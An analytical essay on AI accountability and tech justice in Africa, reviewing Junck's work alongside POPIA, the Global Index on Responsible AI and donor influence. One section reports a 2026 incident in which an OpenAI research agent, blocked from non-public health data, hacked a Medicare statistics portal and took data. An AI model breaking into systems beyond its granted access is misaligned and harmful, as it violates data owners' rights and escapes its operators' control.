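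This case includes every step of Junck's argument, but several steps depend on the department's choices. The department could have told the agent to apply the legal test and ignore past decisions, or trained it only on decisions that had survived an appeal. The model might still have picked up the old rankings from the text it learned language from, but testers could have looked for them. So the argument works as a warning about what is likely to happen, but it doesn't prove that it must happen with every agent.

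### Agents without humanness, officials without reasons

An engineer may call a system agentic simply because it breaks a task into steps and carries them out. That doesn't imply the system is humanlike, and hardly anyone mistakes a trading program for a person. This objection holds against Junck's wider examples. Her text does answer it for the narrower ones, because promoters also want agents to act as therapists and carers, and people understand those roles as relationships. Cearns, whose approach is close to Junck's, cites the anthropologist Lucy Suchman's point that people in many Euro-American settings build robots to look like independent, rational individuals, and that the human labour behind them becomes obvious only when the robots are in storage or being repaired.

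Human officials often explain their decisions badly too, and they refused people on thin or unstated grounds long before they could blame software. Junck partly anticipates this when she writes that systems run by humans must "at least feign attentiveness" to nuance and to people's dependence on each other. Even a feigned hearing has some value because the applicant has met someone whose conduct a lawyer can question.

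But an agent could be easier to check than an official. An auditor can run the same file through an agent thousands of times, changing only the nationality, which isn't possible with a human caseworker. This helps the applicant only if somebody has a duty to run the test and disclose the result.

### What South African law requires

Junck writes that nobody asks AI to trace its reasoning for the people it affects, which is too strong as a description of the law. Section 71 of South Africa's *Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013* restricts decisions "based solely" on automated processing meant to profile people, if the decisions have legal consequences for them or affect them substantially. The profile might cover their creditworthiness, health or conduct.

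One exception covers decisions connected with a contract. An organisation may make such a decision automatically if it grants what the person asked for. If it refuses, it must have taken appropriate measures to protect the person's interests. It must let the person make representations and provide enough information about the "underlying logic" for them to do so. A bank whose software turns down a loan would be a typical case. Another exception covers decisions under a law or code of conduct that specifies protective measures.

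This section might not protect the woman in the invented case, for two reasons. If a caseworker approves each draft with a click, the department can argue that the decision was not solely automated. Also, the explicit duty to reveal the underlying logic falls under the contract exception, and a refugee application is not a contract. South Africa's constitution separately entitles people to written reasons when administrative action harms their rights, but a letter can give reasons without explaining how the software reached them.

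The legal scholar Zinhle Novazi comes to a similar conclusion in *Automated Decision-Making and the Right to an Explanation Under POPIA* (Novazi, 2025). POPIA doesn't explicitly grant a right to an explanation, though some scholars infer one from section 71 and related provisions. Novazi warns that organisations could avoid section 71 by adding a person who rubber-stamps the result. Under European guidance, a reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's top court went further in its 2023 ruling on the German credit-scoring firm SCHUFA, holding that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

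Novazi also warns that reviewers without the time, expertise or incentive to challenge a system may become scapegoats for it. This supports Junck's case, because the human oversight that survey respondents wanted could give them someone to blame who had no real control. Novazi recommends an explicit right to an explanation, as well as independent audits. The audits could include the rerun files described above.

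Another part of the Act counts against Junck, who ties accountability to intention, which machines seem to lack. Under section 99, people can sue the responsible organisation for damages over breaches of section 71 "whether or not there is intent or negligence" (Government Gazette, 2013). A court can therefore order the organisation to pay without deciding whether the software understood anything, though the organisation has some defences, such as showing that compliance was not reasonably practicable.

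### An essay without users

Junck reports no interviews or observations in *Almost Human?* and describes no one who uses an AI agent, so her claim that people tend to explain injustice away as a data problem is only a plausible impression. She could reply that researchers need to clarify concepts before they start fieldwork, and she does name the shortage of research in Africa as part of the problem.

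Junck fears that people will accept AI agents as "close enough" to human, but her own fieldwork gives a reason to doubt this. The Tinder users she studied kept renegotiating what the app was for, and people who live with agents may likewise be unwilling to accept them as near-human. An ethnographer could test this by following caseworkers and applicants through a real automated system.

### Who answered for the Medicare breach?

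A 2026 breach in Australia tests the claim that nobody has to account for what an agent does. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and texts. On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and took public and non-public data. Junck had written of agents' "perceived capacity" to plan and adapt, but by 2026 agents could actually do both.

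OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records or personal information. The case therefore tests Junck's claims about accountability, but not her claims about degrees of humanness.

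OpenAI and the prime minister both described the incident in language that fits her account. OpenAI reported a "security vulnerability" that "an OpenAI model" had identified. The prime minister blamed "a rogue AI agent" in a media release, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Neither phrase refers to the people who ran an agent without the safeguards typical of public models.

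Even so, OpenAI acknowledged the agent as its own, and the government treated the breach as more than a glitch. On 10 November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, which include considering mandatory reports of AI safety incidents and options for a "failure to prevent" offence. Such an offence could make a company answerable for what its agent did without proof that the agent, or anyone else, intended it. Information Age also reports plans for a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties" in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

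Most of this concerns the next breach. For the June one, The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) mentioned a possible law-enforcement response in September, but the government has not released the review's findings. The public therefore knows whose agent broke in but has no official finding on who was at fault. It knows the timeline largely because Senator Fatima Payman asked for the correspondence and a minister released almost 100 pages. A refugee who received an unexplained refusal letter would be unlikely to have a senator asking on her behalf.

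## Who sets the rules: Junck's 2026 writing on tech justice

Australia could respond to the Medicare breach with a review and plans for new penalties. A few weeks before that breach, Junck (2026) had asked in *Rethinking Norm-Setting in Africa's Digital Present* why African institutions so rarely set the terms for technology companies. Junck starts with RightsCon, a yearly gathering on human rights and technology, which was due to meet in Zambia in May but was cancelled after reports of Chinese pressure on the Zambian government.

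Junck's central claim is that global debates about AI treat Africa as a place of opportunity and risk, but rarely as "a site of normative authority", meaning a source of rules. She thinks that, as a result, people don't know where to seek redress, companies largely decide for themselves what is fair, and civic groups have less and less room to make claims.

African bodies do write rules. In 2024, the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights urged states to keep the internet open around elections. In 2025, it resolved to develop guidelines for monitoring whether technology companies protect the integrity of information. The Centre for Human Rights at the University of Pretoria welcomed that decision. A Kenyan court has applied its orders against a social media company to the company's operations outside Kenya, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

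Junck knows about this kind of work and complains that others overlook it. Research ICT Africa's *Beyond fairness* (2026) offers some support for her complaint, citing a UN advisory body's finding that 118 countries remain outside the major AI governance initiatives. But African governments ignore African rules too. Global Voices' *The signal we cannot ignore* (2026) reports that Cameroon cut electronic communications from 23 October to 7 November, despite the Commission's resolution.

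Junck uses "tech justice" to mean the continuing struggle over who benefits from digital systems, who is harmed and who gets a remedy. She writes that it is "never fully absent or present", and that access to tools can't bring it about. A driver with a smartphone can use a ride-hailing app, but the company can still cut his pay. Research ICT Africa contrasts justice with fairness, which often means treating similar cases alike. An app that underpaid every driver equally would be fair in that sense, but justice also requires asking who owns the app and who keeps the money.

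Junck's definition makes it hard to tell whether a country is getting closer to justice, because it treats justice as never fully achieved. Counting how many people obtained a remedy, and how long they waited, would help.

### Good laws and a hundred staff

The article draws on *Advancing Tech Justice in Africa*, a report on Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa that GCG launched with the Centre for Human Rights on 30 March 2026. Junck wrote the article alone but credits the report to a joint research team. In its launch notice, the Global Center on AI Governance (2026) says that strategic litigation is growing, but that weak enforcement, patchy ratification of treaties and limited access to remedies hinder justice.

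According to Khusoko (2026), a news site that covered the launch, Mukelani Dimba of South Africa's Information Regulator said that his institution had about 100 staff to regulate more than three million data processors, or about 30,000 per employee. The regulator's only fine, of about $279,000, was against the Department of Justice. Before the 2024 elections, civil society groups asked four digital platforms how they were protecting the vote. Three refused to answer, arguing that the regulator had no jurisdiction over companies based abroad.

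Nigeria has been more forceful. Its competition authority fined Meta $220 million for discriminatory and exploitative practices, and a tribunal upheld the fine in April 2025. Meta then threatened to withdraw Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp from the country. The case complicates the report's picture of sophisticated laws with weak outcomes. But Nigeria is a market of some 240 million people, and Meta's threat shows what a smaller country might face if it tried the same thing.

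### Drivers, protesters and a softened policy

Junck's Nigerian case is ride-hailing, where opaque algorithms determine drivers' pay and whether they can work. Khusoko adds that Uber, Bolt and similar companies classify drivers as independent contractors, who pay for fuel, are liable for accidents and can lose their accounts without explanation or appeal. Junck presents ride-hailing as an example of a lively technology sector growing alongside harmful working conditions.

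Independent evidence supports part of this. In *Flows Before Borders* (2026), the media scholar Iginio Gagliardone recounts how Mark MacGann's revelations about Uber showed executives treating African drivers as expendable. The company attracted them with promises of entrepreneurship and later squeezed their earnings. Drivers in South Africa sued Uber over working conditions in 2018. Neither source covers Nigeria specifically or shows how the algorithms work there, so they support the claim that drivers get a bad deal but not the claim that algorithms discipline them.

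In Kenya, the same tools helped people organise and exposed them to harm. Campaigners used #EndFemicideKE to protest against the killing of women and #RejectFinanceBill2024 to oppose a tax bill. But women also faced violence online, and activists came under heavier surveillance. Junck adds that rural communities' needs gradually disappear from view as politics and public services move online. She gives no figures for any of this, but the case shows why she won't count connectivity as justice, since protesters can't easily campaign online without being exposed to surveillance.

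Junck uses South Africa as an example of strong principles but fragile practice. She writes that the country is considered a leader in responsible AI, but that many people there still find the digital economy extractive because of inequality and language barriers. She also sees a hopeful trend in South African-led technology initiatives, which she says protect workers best.

Gagliardone's comparison of two versions of South Africa's data and cloud policy is a good independent check. The 2021 draft declared that "data generated in South Africa shall be the property of South Africa". By 2024 the draft's criticism of foreign technology companies had almost disappeared, and the same section praised the free flow of data across borders. The government weakened the principle itself before anyone had tried to enforce it. McLeod reports that the World Bank left South Africa off its list of countries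 with a national AI strategy, which is another reason to doubt the country's standing as a leader.

### School materials, drones and a merger

Junck's most encouraging case is Mali. When the country moved from French to indigenous languages, schools needed curricula written from scratch, and the organisation RobotsMali used AI to produce culturally relevant materials. The government had set the policy and local people used AI to carry it out, which is nearly the reverse of the crossroads caricature she criticised in 2022. She doesn't report whether the children learned more, and she warns that the approach will spread fairly only with lasting support for teachers and planning for equity.

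Pilot projects in Uganda to deliver medicine by drone also promised access for hard-to-reach places. Junck sees three pitfalls: uncertain community acceptance, weak rules on access and data safety, and investment that is usually short-term. The last is probably the most serious, because a clinic that relies on drones is in trouble when the pilot ends. But she names no project and gives no delivery figures, so the case is more useful for working out what to ask about a pilot than for learning what went wrong in one.

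When Uber acquired its rival Careem in Egypt, the competition authority attached conditions, including limits on pricing and closer oversight of data. Junck argues that the merger still concentrated power in ways that "may worsen conditions for drivers". This is a prediction, and she gives no figures for earnings before and after the merger. The case is still useful because merger review is one of the few occasions when regulators routinely act before harm occurs. If the authority's conditions failed, that would cast some doubt on the foresight she recommends elsewhere.

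### What the Global Index measures

Junck writes that 30 of the 40 African countries assessed in the *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2024) lack robust safeguards. She is one of the index's seven authors. Her article doesn't explain what makes a safeguard robust.

GCG builds the index by turning international commitments, such as UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics and the OECD's AI principles, into indicators. For the second edition, it hired a local expert in each of 135 countries to gather evidence. The indicators cover government policy and whether it is carried out, the work of civil society, and wider enabling conditions. They span public services, ethics and sustainability, inclusion, labour and skills, and safety. A high score doesn't mean a country uses much AI. Whitehead (2026) makes this distinction in the headline *Nigeria Tops Africa on Responsible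 AI Governance Index*.

The index's second edition came out on 8 July 2026, five weeks after Junck's article, according to Financial Nigeria's *Global index warns AI is advancing faster than govts can protect people*. The world average was about 35 out of 100. Africa's was 21.79, the lowest of any region, Le360 reports in *Africa’s AI ambitions outpace regulation, new global index warns*. Nigeria scored 45.93, the highest in Africa, and rose 42 places to 38th overall, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria Ranks First in Africa, 38th Globally in Responsible AI Index* (2026).

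Nigeria, Egypt, Kenya, Ghana, Benin and Morocco were the only six of the 39 African countries to score above the world average. South Africa, the supposed leader, was not among them. Its failed AI policy can't be the reason, because the data ends in September 2025, months before the draft came out. The 33 countries that fell short also don't show a change since 2024, because scoring below average is not the same as lacking robust safeguards.

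The new edition does support Junck's complaint about "soft laws" that set ideals without penalties. The Global Center on AI Governance reports in its press release, *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*, that it found 170 cases of African frameworks covering a policy area, and that only 21% of these are legally enforceable. The weakness isn't unique to Africa, since the figure is 22% for the Global South as a whole, compared with 58% for the Global North.

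African governments had put 66% of their frameworks on labour and skills into practice, but only 20% of those on ethics and sustainability. Much of the progress on labour and skills may consist of retraining courses rather than protections for workers, since 72 countries worldwide have frameworks on retraining and only 39 have frameworks on labour protection.

Gagliardone argues that indexes tend to present Africa as a list of things it lacks. This is a more awkward problem for Junck because GCG's index could do the same. It scores African countries against global principles, while she complains that nobody treats Africa as a source of them. GCG can reply that African governments also adopted UNESCO's text and that local experts gathered the evidence. But a country that came up with a good rule outside the indicators would still get little credit for it.

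### Cables, data and colonial patterns

Digital colonialism is the claim that today's trade in data, labour and infrastructure repeats colonial patterns of extraction. Junck sees this pattern in the assumptions that natural resources are free to take and that labour and data don't require fair pay. She dates these assumptions to the colonial partition of Africa. She adds that some undersea cables follow routes once used in the slave trade.

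Junck doesn't name a cable or cite a map. Some overlap between cable and shipping routes is likely, but both link coastal cities by practical routes, so a shared path is weak evidence of a shared purpose. An Angolan company owns one of the closest matches, the South Atlantic Cable System between Angola and Brazil. The cables work as an image of history, but they aren't evidence of who profits now.

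Labour is much better evidence. Gagliardone describes content moderators in Kenya who worked ten-hour shifts under digital surveillance for a fraction of European or American pay, and developed post-traumatic stress disorder from what they saw. They took Meta and its contractor Sama to court, and Kenyan judges ruled against Meta. He calls the supply chain behind AI colonial, so he and Junck agree about the exploitation, but he puts more weight than she does on the workers' resistance and on what Africans might build from their own traditions.

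Comparing data collection to colonial extraction can mislead policymakers. Unlike a mine that ships its gold abroad, a hospital that sends a copy of its records abroad still has them. South Africa's 2021 draft policy treated data as property to keep and sell. Gagliardone objects that the value lies in the ability to use data, which only a few large firms can do at scale. If South Africa withheld all of its data, those firms would continue operating without it.

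He would rather see African countries pool data across borders for particular purposes, such as health or farming. He calls this approach "networked sovereignty", adapting an idea from the philosopher Achille Mbembe, who argues that flows mattered more than borders in precolonial Africa. One model is Celtel's One Network, which from 2007 let customers cross borders in East and Central Africa without changing SIM cards. Another is the work of researchers who train models on whole language families such as Bantu, because many single languages have too little digital text.

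One Network later collapsed, which Gagliardone blames on political fragmentation and corporate greed. His explanation sounds much like Junck's account of power. His examples show that Africans can design something different, but he says less about how to protect it from a company or government that wants to shut it down.

### Would investment do more?

A simpler objection to Junck is that countries without AI companies, capital or computers will have little influence, whatever laws they pass. WITSA (2026), a technology industry body, compared economies around the world and concluded that an economy's standing depends most on the formation of AI companies and the capital around them. Economies also scored lowest in this area on average, at 30.6 compared with 62.8 for data. The Global Center on AI Governance (GCG) accepts part of this objection, and in a submission to the UN it asks for a dedicated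 global fund for computing power in the Global South.

The three countries in the tech justice report suggest that investment doesn't bring safeguards with it. According to Khusoko, South Africa had 56 data centres in mid-2025, Kenya 19 and Nigeria 17. GCG's index ranks them in the reverse order. Three countries are too few to establish a rule, but they show that a country can have more investment than another and weaker protection.

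Investment can also cause harm. Foxglove's *Civil society calls on Human Rights Commission* announces a complaint by five organisations about South Africa's data centre boom. The country's known facilities have a disclosed capacity of roughly 500 megawatts, equal to more than a quarter of Cape Town's peak electricity demand. Investment probably matters most for whether Africans own much of the AI economy, but a new data centre won't give a driver who has lost his account the appeal he needs.

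### Junck's remedies and the African AI safety agenda

Junck wants governments to act before harm occurs, especially in health and labour, and to hear from the people most affected before they make big decisions. In the Nigerian case, that could mean requiring a reason and a human appeal before a company may deactivate a driver's account. She also calls for:

- public education about digital technology and rights;
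- support for legal expertise and litigation;
- model laws for regions, and coalitions to put them into practice;
- research that connects technical, legal and organising skills;
- long-term, flexible funding for projects that communities lead;
- implementation plans that specify who is responsible for what.

The list is sensible but has no costs or order of priority. Litigation support is easy to justify because only a few technology lawsuits in Africa have ended successfully, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. But someone still has to enforce a court victory, and South Africa's Information Regulator has 100 people. Hiring more staff there would be a good place to start. Some useful work is also cheap. Khusoko reports that South Africa's Human Rights Commission found that government documents weren't machine-readable, which kept African sources out of AI training data.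 The commission raised this with the minister, and government publishers agreed to fix it without a fine or a lawsuit.

*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams et al., 2025), which Junck co-wrote a year earlier, sorts risks more systematically, using three categories from the *International AI Safety Report 2025*: malicious use, malfunction and systemic risks. Samuel Segun, Junck's colleague at GCG, led the work, and Junck is sixth of 25 authors. Malicious use includes election deepfakes and scams in Ghana in which criminals imitate relatives to steal mobile money. Malfunction includes diagnostic tools that stop when the power fails and biased models. Systemic risks come from AI's wider effects on society.

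In her article, Junck writes that people experience harms as a "farrago", a jumble that doesn't divide neatly into categories. For example, if an app deactivates a driver's account by mistake, that is a malfunction. If the app works as designed and thousands of drivers lose bargaining power, the risk is systemic. Either way, the driver can't work tomorrow and needs to know whom to call. The categories are still worth keeping, because anyone who wants to count cases or warn other countries has to sort them somehow.

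The paper's five-part plan consists of:

1. policy that puts the human rights of the most vulnerable first;
2. an African AI Safety Institute;
3. public AI literacy;
4. an early warning system, with tests in at least 25 African languages;
5. a yearly African Union forum on AI safety and security.

Literacy and rights appear in both lists. Junck says little in her article about how anyone would find a dangerous fault in a model, and the institute and the language tests fill that technical gap. She writes that African Union efforts often stall because countries do little at home. The plan's yearly forum could easily stall for the same reason. Segun and colleagues found that only 26.8% of the states measured showed any concrete activity on AI safety, accuracy or reliability.

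The Global Center on AI Governance (GCG) is now trying to combine the two approaches. According to its latest annual report, its new safety hub with the University of Cape Town is holding learning circles with community organisations to build a register of AI harms to women and girls. The register's categories would then come partly from people who have experienced these harms, which is closer to what Junck means by setting norms.

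### Who pays for criticism of donors?

Junck also writes that donors hold back civil society in all three countries by "determining agendas based on profit interests". The claim is bold because she is head of research at an organisation that depends on grants and commissions. A note above her article discloses this income and names Luminate as the report's funder.

Luminate's money is the less worrying kind, because the funder isn't selling anything to the countries in the report. But a donor with no interest in profit can still shape an agenda, and Luminate has views of its own. Its regional director, Toyin Akinniyi, told the launch audience that "surveillance capitalism is not inevitable". Luminate seems very unlikely to commission a report on why Africa should welcome more big technology companies.

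Corporate work by the Global Center on AI Governance (GCG) is a better test. In 2025, Google commissioned GCG to draft model frameworks for testing AI and for protecting data across borders. The same programme included a training toolkit for African data protection authorities and a white paper on cloud policy. Google sells cloud services and handles a great deal of personal data, so it was paying to train its own potential regulators. GCG's *Research* lists a training playbook piloted for South Africa's Information Regulator in July 2025, which appears to be part of this work. The regulator can certainly use the training, but it would be better if someone other than Google had paid for it.

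There is no sign that these commissions softened the tech justice report. On 23 February 2026, GCG published a study commissioned by Meta on aligning AI rules across Africa, the Middle East and Türkiye. Five weeks later it launched the report, which, according to Khusoko, criticises Meta for giving Nigerians fewer choices over their data than Europeans. But a funder's influence is more likely to show in the questions a research group never asks. GCG could resolve some of the doubt by publishing its contracts, including who chose each topic and whether the funder could request changes before publication.
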